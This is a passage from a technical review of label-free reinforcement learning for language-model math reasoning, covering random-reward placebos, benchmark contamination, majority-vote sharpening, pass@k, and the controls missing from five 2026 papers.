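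| Random-reward experiment | If clipping is essential | If leaked questions are essential | If prior strength is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch, so no clipping | no gain | gain possible | gain possible |
| Unseen questions, task the model is good at | gain | no gain | gain |
| Unseen questions, task the model is bad at | probably no gain | no gain | no gain |

The generated arithmetic test belongs in the last row, because the starting model almost never earned the full reward. All three explanations predict the failure Wu and colleagues observed, so the test doesn't help distinguish between them. The Operation results belong in the middle row and are evidence against the claim that the gain requires leaked questions. Evidence for the first row is contradictory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, notes that the studies used different prompts,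 clipping settings and models, and concludes that the question remains open.

A more decisive experiment would train the same model with random rewards, with and without clipping, for an equal number of updates and over several seeds. It would then test the model on MATH-500 and on a new set that pairs each MATH-500 question with a newly written one on the same topic, chosen so that the starting model solves both sets equally often. Contamination would be the likely cause of a gain that appeared only on MATH-500, while an equal gain on both sets would have to come from something that doesn't depend on having seen the questions.

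### Running a placebo properly

Researchers can protect their results from this dispute without settling it. Shao and colleagues now recommend including spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. For a fair comparison, the random-reward runs need the same starting model, questions, prompt, settings and rule for choosing the checkpoint as the main runs. They also need to be long enough, because random rewards work more slowly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to gain from them only after 100 steps, when other rewards had already worked. A comparison at step 50 would have exaggerated the advantage of every other reward.

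Both rewards need several training seeds. Suppose the scores of runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run each, the difference between two rewards has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a lead of 5.7 points is inconclusive. With three runs each, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the same lead is about 2.3 standard errors. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, one run takes about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so three placebo runs would add about three days on a machine with eight of them.

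A coin-toss reward also leaves out the effect of rewarding readable answers. A closer control for majority voting would keep that effect and randomise the rest. Suppose 12 of 16 responses have a readable answer and the vote rewards 6 of them. The control would reward 6 of those 12 at random and none of the other 4. The number of rewards, the size of the advantages and the penalty for unreadable answers would match the real vote. If voting still produced a larger gain than the control, the difference would have to come from which answers it rewards.

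### Models and questions that make the test informative

The placebo is most useful on a model that doesn't improve with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good choice for mathematics because its MATH-500 score fell after training with random rewards. OLMo2 is useful for a different reason: researchers can search its published training data for the test questions. Models that have already had extensive RL are less suitable. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's own instruction-tuned models barely improved, even when the reward was based on correct answers.

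Success on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker evidence than success on Qwen, Llama and OLMo2, because the three Qwen models come from the same developer and share signs of contamination. A failure on another family may only mean that settings chosen for Qwen suit the other model badly. Training that model with correct answers would show whether it can learn at all in that set-up.

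Fresh questions test for contamination more directly. AIME 2025 was held after the models that Shao and colleagues tested were released, and most of the spurious gains disappeared on it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers and 10.2 when rewarded at random. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers still worked clearly better than the other four rewards, including majority vote, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With eight responses per question and an accuracy of around 10%, a gain of 4.5 points is only about 1.7 standard errors of response sampling.

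This is a poor result for label-free RL on the model that produced many of its largest reported gains. It doesn't prove that the AIME 2024 gains came from memory, because the 2025 questions may be harder. The untrained model also scored much lower on them when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it. But rewarding correct answers did raise the 2025 score, so difficulty alone can't explain why rewarding the majority vote did so much worse there.

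Whether a benchmark is fresh depends on the model. AIME 2025 is safe for Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024. Qwen3 appeared in April 2025, about two months after the competition, so its training data could include the questions. Wu and colleagues also report signs of memorisation in Qwen3 on older benchmarks, similar to those in Qwen2.5. AIME 2026 is safer for Qwen3.

One year of AIME is too small to detect a gain of a few points, so researchers could combine it with other recent competitions, or rewrite old problems with different numbers and a different story. Changing the story matters because Qwen2.5-Math-7B coped well when Shao and colleagues changed only the numbers in familiar questions, but stopped using code when they retold the questions in a new setting. Researchers could then test the starting model and the models trained with correct answers, votes and random rewards on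 all of these questions, to see whether the advantage of the votes remains when both the numbers and the wording are new.

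## Does the trained model do more than repeat its own majority answer?

If a model trained with majority-vote rewards outperforms one trained with coin-toss rewards on fresh questions, it has learned something from the votes. It may have learned only to give its most common answer more often. This effect, called sharpening, can raise a score by tens of points without making the model able to solve any question it couldn't already solve. A majority vote over the starting model's responses gives much the same benefit without training, so it is the natural baseline for the trained model.

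### How sharpening changes a score

Suppose a model answers question A correctly in 40% of its responses and spreads the rest over 20 wrong answers at 3% each. On question B, it answers correctly in 30% of responses but gives the same wrong answer in 45%. A majority-vote reward will usually favour the right answer on A and the wrong one on B.

He and colleagues calculate what one round of training would do if the model fully optimised this reward, with a KL penalty of weight β holding it near its previous version. Each response that ends in the winning answer gains probability by the same factor, w = e^(1/β), relative to every other response. If the winning answer has a share p of the responses:

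new share = p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

The table applies the formula with w = 2.

| Rounds of training | Right on A | Right on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 13% | 43% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% | 46% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 49% |

The average approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the starting model's most common answer was right. Pure sharpening can't raise the average above that share.

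He and colleagues describe this process in their main theorem. If the winning answer to a question never changes and its share grows at every update, that share approaches 100% and responses with any other answer disappear. The remaining responses keep their relative frequencies, so the model doesn't come to prefer a better solution among those that reach the winning answer.

The second assumption is slightly too weak for this conclusion. For example, a share that goes from 40% to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on grows at every step but never passes 60%. The theorem's rate, a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, also assumes full optimisation, whereas real training takes one small step at a time.

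The first assumption matters more. The theorem treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can change the most common answer to another. When two answers are close, random sampling can also change which one wins, as Lin and colleagues saw with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the winning answers were still changing often, and in 3.3% after the votes had settled.

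### Training on one question at a time

To remove the influence of other questions, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight responses per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, so this experiment tests a confidence reward rather than majority voting.

Training changed the correctness of the greedy answer on only three of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether right or wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

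This is good evidence of sharpening, although 25 problems give only a rough estimate of how often answers flip (the 95% interval is about 3% to 31%). Even the two corrections may not be new solutions. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so its answer can differ from the most common answer among sampled responses, and the right answer may already have been common in those samples.

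### When is the most common answer right?

A vote can fail by chance or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues give formulas for these two errors, but only for questions with two possible answers, where the right answer must have a probability above one half to be the most probable. With more possible answers, it only has to be more probable than each wrong answer.

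The table shows roughly how often the right answer wins when the remaining responses are scattered. It uses a normal approximation and splits ties evenly.

| Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Wins with 64 responses | Wins with 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | almost always | almost always |
| 40% | 35% | 68% | 97% |
| 40% | 45% | 33% | 4% |

More responses help in the middle row but hurt in the last. Wang and colleagues saw the benefit when they trained on AMC questions, where going from 16 to 64 responses made the votes and the resulting accuracy steadier.

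Agreement between responses doesn't show which row a question belongs in. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, the average share of responses giving the most common answer rose towards 100%, but almost none of those answers were correct, and accuracy fell to zero. Without an answer key or another outside check, a user could think the model was becoming reliably correct.

Other label-free signals might identify a correct answer that loses the majority vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer gets seven votes and the right one gets four. Its method divides each answer's votes by the average token entropy of the responses that gave that answer. The right answer outweighs the wrong one if the wrong answer's entropy is more than 1.75 times as high as the right answer's. The method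 also rewards uncommon answers that the model gives confidently.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.8% on AIME 2024 with this reward, compared with 15.8% for plain voting. If both scores come from 16 responses per question, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors of response sampling. The method also relies on confident minority answers being right more often, which won't hold for every model.

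### Scores above the starting majority

The best evidence against pure sharpening comes from test-time training. On every benchmark Zuo and colleagues tested, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on average than a majority vote over 64 responses from the starting model. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, both avg@16 and maj@16 rose during training, whereas pure sharpening would have left maj@16 almost unchanged.

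Zuo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop in which the model's votes become more accurate as it improves, and the better votes improve it further. Voting over the trained model's responses raised accuracy again, so the model had not yet settled on one answer to every question.

In an appendix, He and colleagues checked whether 64 votes were too few by sampling up to 1,024 responses per question from the starting models. Scores are percentages.

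| Score | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, maj@2 | 28.1 | 33.2 |
| Starting model, maj@32 | 38.4 | 49.2 |
| Starting model, maj@1024 | 37.3 | 50.8 |
| Trained model, avg@32 | 48.9 | 68.1 |

The vote scores level off by about 32 responses, so more votes would not close the gaps of 11.6 and 17.3 points. The two papers share several authors and the trained scores are the same as in the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

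The appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but it is almost certainly AMC. The trained scores exactly match Zuo and colleagues' AMC results, not their AIME results of 15.8% and 40.2%. The maj@2 scores of 28.1% and 33.2% also suggest AMC. A vote between two responses is no better on average than one response, and these scores are close to the models' starting averages on AMC, not AIME. On the 83 AMC questions, the gaps equal about 10 and 14 questions. The most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least that many, unless the two models' scores were measured differently.

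The headline AIME result looks less impressive when compared with the model's own majority answers. Zuo and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answers were right on 37% of the questions. Learning to repeat those answers could therefore have raised its average from 12.9% to about 37%, and the trained model reached 40.2%. The remaining 3 points equal about one question out of 30. However, their separate maj@64 comparison shows a considerable margin over the starting model's majority answers on AIME too, so how much the model gained beyond repeating them depends on which measurement of the starting votes is more accurate. Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference between the two measurements, since training used 1.0 for this model and the main evaluation used 0.6.

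### Can missing answers explain the extra gain?

Majority accuracy is usually less sensitive to missing answers than average accuracy. Suppose that 30 of 100 responses give the right answer, 20 give various wrong answers and 50 stop before giving one. Average accuracy is 30%, but the right answer still wins the vote if unfinished responses are left out. If the model then learns to finish, and the 50 extra answers are right as often as the others, average accuracy doubles to 60% and the majority answer is still right.

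A starting majority score therefore already makes up for many unfinished responses, and a trained model that beats it has probably done more than learn to finish. But this protection can fail in three ways:

- The scoring program may treat every missing answer as the same vote. In the example, "no answer" would win with 50 votes, and the starting model would get no credit.
- Correct solutions may be longer. If 10 responses state the right answer, 15 state the same wrong answer and 75 are cut off, the wrong answer wins even if most of the 75 were heading for the right one.
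- No response may contain a readable answer, which leaves nothing to count.

The published results give some reason to check for these problems. Zuo and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final avg@16 on AMC exceeded its starting maj@16 by more than 20 points. The paper by He and colleagues reports a starting maj@16 of 38.1%, only 10.8 points below the trained score of 48.9%. If Zuo and colleagues' training run also ended near 48.9%, their starting vote must have scored below 29%, hardly better than a single response. Either different sampling settings or votes for missing answers could explain that low score.

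An unsuitable prompt can also lower the starting majority score by causing the same mistake in many responses, which voting can't correct. Zuo and colleagues' starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was far below what the model reached without a chat template, so a better prompt might also have made its starting votes more accurate. The trained model should therefore have to beat the starting model's vote under the starting model's best prompt, with missing answers left out of the count.

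Even after these corrections, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has found answers it wasn't already producing. On question B, 30% of the responses give the right answer and 45% give its main rival. Suppose the model gives the rival answer because it often skips a final check, and training on other questions weakens that habit. The right answer could then become the most common one, although the model was already producing it before training. This would be a real improvement, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it comes from training on other questions. Random rewards can also change general habits in some models, so beating the starting majority doesn't prove that the votes caused the change.

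### What pass@k adds

Pass@k shows whether the right answer was within the starting model's reach at all. For a question with n saved responses, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen responses are wrong. For example, if one response out of 64 is correct, pass@16 is 25%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over questions.

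Ten rounds of sharpening with w = 2 would raise average accuracy across both questions but cut pass@64 by almost half. On question B, the starting model would almost certainly give the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. After training, the right answer would have a probability of about 0.07%, and pass@64 would be 4%. On question A, pass@64 was nearly 100% from the start, so it can't rise much.

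Direct measurements of pass@k in label-free training are scarce. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that standard label-free training caused a severe collapse in pass@k, which is what sharpening predicts. A training objective designed to improve pass@k, which works when correct answers are available, recovered only part of the loss. The paper attributes this to unreliable labels on questions where the model's responses disagree, which are the questions where exploring different answers matters most.

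The appendix by He and colleagues does not fill this gap. They conclude that training lets the model solve a broader range of problems, but they compared the trained model's average accuracy with the starting model's majority accuracy, not with the starting model's pass@k. Their comparison would count a right answer as a new success even if the starting model had already given it in 10% of its responses, as long as it lost every majority vote.

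Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. A model that guessed uniformly among AIME's thousand possible answers would have a pass@1024 of 64%. On a test with four options per question, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Evaluators can identify guesses by reading the working in the correct responses.

A finite sample can also miss solutions that the model is able to produce. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is a more than even chance that 64 responses will contain no correct answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%, and 1,024 failures with a rate of up to 0.3%. When a question looks newly solved after 64 attempts, the model may only have become more reliable at answering it.

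### Gains and losses on individual questions

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some questions falls. Lin and colleagues tracked individual questions through majority-vote training in three models. Overall, 44.5% of the questions were already solvable before training, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, and 21.6% lost accuracy. They conclude that most of the average gain is sharpening, in which the model more consistently gives answers it could already produce.

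The results vary greatly between models. On MATH-500:

| Model | Newly solved | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The two columns use different standards. A question counts as newly solved only if it goes from almost no success to success, but it can count as degraded after losing only part of its accuracy. A question that rises from 30% to 100% would not appear in the first column. The comparison therefore exaggerates the harm relative to the benefit, but it still shows how few questions went from unsolved to solved.

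Qwen3-4B is the clearest example of a large gain with almost no new solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only two of the 500 questions count as newly solved. The study says the model reliably answered 74.4% of the questions correctly before training, which is impossible if single responses scored 52.9% under the same conditions. Unfinished responses in the starting evaluation could explain the mismatch. The model also scored only 3.3% on AIME 2024 before training, whereas the larger Qwen3-8B scored 26.9% in Zuo and colleagues' tests.

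Wang and colleagues found more evidence that training can take a model beyond its starting majority answers. They recorded which MATH-500 questions the starting model's majority vote got right, then tracked those questions while training with a variant of majority voting. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of these questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them. Both also solved some questions that the starting vote had got wrong, so the starting majority is not a strict limit, though the vote had already got most of the questions they solved right. To count the new successes as new solutions, the researchers would also need to show that the starting model almost never reached those answers.

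### What instruction-tuned models show

Instruction-tuned models are a useful test because they usually finish their responses and state an answer. If a label-free reward taught new solutions, these models should improve too, whereas sharpening would help less in a model that is already confident. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, confidence rewards gave instruction-tuned models little benefit. Among the mixtures of base and instruction-tuned weights, those with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while one with 0.44 hardly improved.

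Zhang and colleagues did not test majority voting, which has improved instruction-tuned models. When Wang and colleagues reran Zuo and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 43.1% to 52.7% on AMC and from 74.0% to 79.5% on MATH-500. Better formatting is less likely to explain these gains than to explain those of base models. But the models trained on the test questions, and sharpening alone could produce gains of this size. The results lack a comparison with the starting model's maj@32 on the same questions.

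### Which results would show a new solution?

Average accuracy alone can't show whether a trained model solves new questions or more reliably gives correct answers it could already reach. The combinations below are more informative, provided the evaluations use the same questions and suitable prompts and treat missing answers the same way.

| Result after training | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
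| avg@k rises to the starting maj@k, and maj@k stays level | the model gives its old majority answers more reliably |
| avg@k rises and pass@k at large k falls | greater reliability, at the cost of some answers it used to reach |
| maj@k rises and pass@k at large k stays level | right answers that used to lose the vote now win it |
| pass@k at large k rises, with sound working | some solutions were practically out of reach before training |

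For a more direct test, researchers could sample 1,024 responses per question from the starting model under each of several good prompts and keep the questions on which every response failed. They would then train the model without answers and test it on those questions. Suppose the trained model solves one of them in half of its responses. The old success rate was probably below 0.3%, so the new rate would be more than 160 times as high. If the reasoning in those responses is sound, researchers could reasonably call this a new solution, even though no finite sample can prove that the old probability was zero.

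Most of the published evidence is in the first three rows. A model that gives its majority answer in one response is still useful, because users no longer need to sample 64 responses and take a vote. But its errors are harder to spot, because sharpening makes responses agree on wrong answers as well as right ones, so users lose disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

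## Which controls would settle a claim, and do recent studies run them?

One experiment can test for most of these artifacts if it trains the same starting model with several different rewards and scores every version, called an arm, the same way. Not every claim needs all five arms below.

### The five arms

| Arm | Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | none, because there is no training | what better instructions achieve alone |
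| Random | a coin toss | what training does regardless of the reward |
| Format | 1 for a readable final answer, otherwise 0 | what finishing and stating an answer is worth |
| Label-free | majority vote or confidence | the method under study |
| True-label | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 | what the same training achieves with an answer key |

The four training arms need the same questions, algorithm, number of updates and number of responses per question. Researchers should also report the number of tokens generated in each arm, because a reward that shortens responses reduces the compute used per update. They should tune every arm with equal effort.

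Shared software makes such comparisons easier. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that runs four label-free methods, including majority voting and Intuitor, on the same code for generation, optimisation and evaluation. For majority voting, the framework uses the winning answer in place of the answer key. For Intuitor, it uses the confidence score as the reward. A random reward or a format check could presumably replace that score without other changes.

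The design needs models from at least two families, including one that random rewards don't improve, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four training arms with three seeds each, run on two models, make 24 runs. If each run took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, as in Shao and colleagues' set-up, one eight-GPU machine would need 24 days.

Every model then answers the training questions and several hundred held-out questions that are newer than both models. A smaller gain on the held-out set could mean that those questions are harder, so training on one half of the benchmark, testing on the other, and then swapping them remains the better test of exposure. Choosing prompts requires a third, labelled set of questions.

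### The pattern that each artifact would produce

| Artifact | Pattern across the arms | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in scoring | differences shrink or change sign with new responses or questions | paired differences with standard errors |
| Luck in training | runs with the same reward differ as much as runs with different rewards | several seeds per arm |
| Poorly prompted starting model | the trained models beat the default prompt but not the tuned one | each trained model against the tuned prompt |
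| Format and stopping | the format arm gains nearly as much as the label-free arm | label-free against format, with one extractor |
| Choices made with test labels | the label-free arm scores much higher at its best checkpoint than at its planned one | the score at the planned stopping point |
| Practice on the test questions | the label-free arm gains more on its training questions than on similar unseen ones | split halves, swapped |
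| General effect of training | the random arm gains too | label-free against random |
| Contamination | even the random arm gains on old questions, but not on equally hard recent ones | old against recent questions |

One row is rarely enough for a diagnosis. For example, the random arm might gain because training helps the model cope with a bad prompt. If its score then levels off near the tuned prompt's score, the prompt is the likely explanation.

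Sharpening is a real change in the model, so it is not in the table. Researchers can check for it by comparing the label-free arm with a majority vote over the starting model's responses, which requires no extra training.

### An invented case: from 25 points to 3

The scores below are invented percentages for one model, averaged over three seeds in each training arm. "Original scoring" uses a default prompt and an extractor that reads only boxed answers. "Better scoring" uses the best prompt for each model and an extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text.

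| Model | Original scoring, training questions | Better scoring, training questions | Better scoring, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45 | 60 | 52 |
| Random | 58 | 62 | 53 |
| Format | 63 | 64 | 55 |
| Label-free, best checkpoint | 70 | 73 | 59 |
| Label-free, planned checkpoint | 68 | 71 | 58 |
| True-label | 74 | 77 | 64 |

The headline gain is 25 points, and it shrinks as the comparison improves:

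| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint against starting model, original scoring | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Planned checkpoint instead of the best | 68 − 45 = 23 |
| Better scoring for both models | 71 − 60 = 11 |
| Held-out instead of training questions | 58 − 52 = 6 |
| Format arm instead of starting model | 58 − 55 = 3 |

The last 3 points are the best estimate of how much the votes add beyond encouraging readable answers. The true-label arm beats the format arm by 9 points, so the votes provide about a third of the benefit of an answer key.

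Whether the 3-point difference is real depends on how much results vary between training runs. Suppose runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 1 point, and sampling 500 held-out questions adds a standard error of 0.45 points to the paired difference. With three runs per arm, the total standard error is √(2 × 1²/3 + 0.45²) = 0.93 points, so the difference is 3.2 standard errors. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. With so few runs, the threshold for significance is closer to 2.8 than to 1.96, so the second result would be inconclusive.

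The 6-point gain on held-out questions still matters to a user, whatever caused it. But if a vote over 32 responses from the starting model scored 60% on those questions, the trained model, at 58%, would need only one response per question to come close to that accuracy, but would not exceed it.

### Why the parts need not add up

The shares of the gain in the second table that are due to scoring and to format depend on the order of the steps. Under the original scoring, the format arm gains 18 points, or 78% of the label-free gain of 23. Under the better scoring, it gains 4 points, or 36% of 11. Both percentages are correct, but the second is lower because the better prompt and extractor have already supplied much of what format training would teach.

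The rewards can also depend on each other. Votes may be too unreliable to help until most responses contain a readable answer, so subtracting the format arm's score would hide part of the benefit of voting. Starting every arm from a model that already finishes and states its answers would reduce this overlap. A paper should still publish the whole grid of scores so that readers can make their own comparisons.

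### Starting with the cheapest controls

In order of cost, the controls are:

1. Checking the published numbers. This takes a calculator. In the main table of Du and colleagues, who weight votes by the model's confidence, the averages for the trained models are at least 1.9 points higher than the means of the five scores beside them. The averages for the untrained models are right. The error barely affects the lead over plain majority voting, but it adds 2 points to the method's average gain over each starting model.
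2. Re-reading saved responses. Researchers can apply a second extractor, count unfinished responses and run a paired test without using a GPU.
3. Generating new responses from existing models. This covers prompt searches, recent questions, majority votes and pass@k. Trying 20 prompts on 200 questions with four responses each takes 16,000 responses, about a tenth of what Zuo and colleagues' AIME run appears to have generated.
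4. Training one extra arm. A format, random or true-label arm costs about as much as the main run.
5. Repeating every arm with new seeds and another model family. This multiplies the cost of the whole experiment.

A team that can run only one control arm should choose the random reward restricted to readable answers, because it controls for both format and the general effect of training.

Every claim requires equal test conditions, repeated responses with standard errors, and a stopping point chosen without the test labels. The table lists the smallest set of additional controls for each kind of claim.

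| Claim | Additional controls |
|---|---|
| This model scores higher on this benchmark | none |
| Training achieves more than a better prompt | tuned prompt for the starting model, one extractor for both |
| The model is better at new problems | tuned prompt, one extractor, recent held-out questions |
| The votes or confidence scores caused the gain | random reward for readable answers, at least three seeds per arm, a second model family |
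| The method nearly matches training with labels | true-label arm on the same questions, held-out scoring, several seeds |
| One label-free method beats another | both methods rerun with equal tuning and several seeds |
| The model solves problems that were out of reach | starting model's pass@k at large k under several prompts, a check of the working |

### What five recent papers report

Five papers from 2026 illustrate current practice. Each modifies Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote training and uses the original method as a baseline. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote is close, and Lin and colleagues do so where the winning answer keeps changing. Du and colleagues use confidence weighting. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give extra votes to responses whose answers match the output of a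 short program. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, have the model rephrase the test questions and train on the new versions too.

These papers are a convenience sample of closely related work, so they can't show how common a practice is. The table covers their main text and main results, so it may miss controls that a team described only in an appendix or did not report.

| | Wang and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
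|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per question | 32 | 16 on AIME, 4 elsewhere | 4 | 16, with only the top-ranked one scored | not stated |
| Uncertainty | none | standard deviation across runs | none | none | none |
| Source of majority-vote baseline | own runs | original paper where possible | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Format or random arm | no | no | no | no | no |
| True-label arm | no | no | no | other groups' models | yes, on separate training questions |
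| Questions absent from training | no | other benchmarks, logic puzzles | no | no | other benchmarks |
| Model families | Qwen, Llama | Qwen, Llama | Qwen, Llama | Qwen, Llama | Qwen |
| Checkpoint reported | final | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Link to code | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Without a control run that uses format or random rewards, these results can't show how much of the gain over the starting model comes from the votes. This matters less for the papers' main claim that each new method beats plain majority voting. Both methods train on the same questions and benefit from many of the same artifacts, so plain voting is a reasonable control if the researchers tuned it well.

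How well it works varies between papers. All but Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500:

| Study | Starting model | Plain majority voting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 43.9 | 61.6 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | 43.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 40.3 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | 43.9 | 52.1 | 57.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | 40.8 | 51.0 | 54.1 |

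Three of the four new methods score lower than plain voting did in the original study. This doesn't prove they are worse, because the sampling settings differ and Wang and colleagues report the final checkpoint, which may not be the best one. But the baseline is about 10 points below its published score, so tuning it better could erase a lead of 3 to 5 points.

Starting scores vary even more. Three of the papers trained Qwen3-4B with plain majority voting:

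| Study | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 0.0 → 36.4 | 12.5 → 71.7 | 50.4 → 88.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3.3 → 36.7 | 19.3 → 71.4 | 52.9 → 89.1 |
| Bai and colleagues | 10.0 → 26.7 | 26.5 → 61.4 | 64.0 → 85.0 |

The MATH-500 gain is 38 points in the first row and 21 in the last, and the difference comes mostly from the starting score. A model that gets none of 480 AIME responses right and then reaches 36.4% by practising on 30 questions without answers was probably failing to finish its responses. Liao and colleagues limit responses to 2,560 tokens. The most informative controls would be a tuned prompt and a longer limit for the starting model. Starting scores can also be a problem for instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.2% on MATH-500 before training in Lin and colleagues' paper, nearly the same as the 77.6% it scores after majority-vote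 training in Bai and colleagues'.

In the most useful test of exposure, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with plain majority voting on one benchmark at a time and scored it on all three.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC | 11.5 | 48.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 |

Training on MATH-500 itself raised the model's MATH-500 score by 40.3 points, and training on the 30 AIME questions instead raised it by 32.8. Practice on the MATH-500 questions therefore explains little of the gain. A likely cause is that the model learned when to stop, since before training it wrote its longest responses to the easiest questions. A format control arm would test this directly. Plain voting did not help on every task, however. On held-out logic puzzles, it lowered another Qwen model's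 accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting aided by an automatic logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

The same paper complicates the evidence that training improves on the starting model's majority answers. A vote over 16 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.2% on AIME and 49.4% on AMC, compared with 15.8% and 48.9% for single responses after majority-vote training. The trained model scored higher only on MATH-500, with 73.0% compared with 65.0%. The AMC vote score is also well above the 38.1% that He and colleagues measured, perhaps because the newer test gave the untrained model more tokens to finish its responses. Liao and colleagues list 61,000 tokens for the 16 responses, or about 3,800 each, which is more than their stated limit.

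Some settings may score well because they were chosen using the test labels. Bai and colleagues rephrase a question only if the share of responses giving the most common answer lies between two thresholds. They compared five pairs of thresholds on MATH-500, and their default pair scored highest for both models tested. Qwen3-4B beats plain voting by 5.3 points with that pair and by 1.2 to 3.7 points with the other four.

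The comparisons with labelled training are weak. Bai and colleagues claim to outperform models trained on large labelled datasets, but they list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B at 2.5% on AIME 2024, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 28.7%. Bai and colleagues set a limit of 3,072 tokens for their own method, and the same limit would cut off many of this model's long solutions.

Du and colleagues did train arms with true labels. On MATH-500, GRPO with correct answers brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 72.8%, compared with 73.0% for plain voting and 73.6% for their method. However, the labelled arm trained on separate questions, while the label-free arms trained on the test questions, so the similar scores don't isolate the value of the labels. Their paper is also the only one of the five with a prompt control. Asking the model to reason step by step added only 1.4 points. A Python prompt in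 the Spurious Rewards paper had raised the same model's score by 24.2 points, so testing a single prompt can miss much larger gains that a search over prompts might find.

Several headline figures describe small differences. Lin and colleagues' 54% improvement on AIME 2025 is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half of the 30 questions. With four responses per question, the rise would be about 1.7 standard errors if the questions were equally hard. Neither score is possible from one set of 120 responses, so the paper may have averaged over runs or checkpoints. Wang and colleagues report that their method matches or beats the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Their table shows 18 wins, five by less than a point, four ties, and two settings in which every method collapsed.

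The largest relative gain that Liao and colleagues report, 31.6%, is a 5-point rise on AIME 2024, or about 2 standard errors. Their better evidence is that the new method beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons. However, they copied some baseline scores from the original paper, so the two methods were not always tested under identical conditions.
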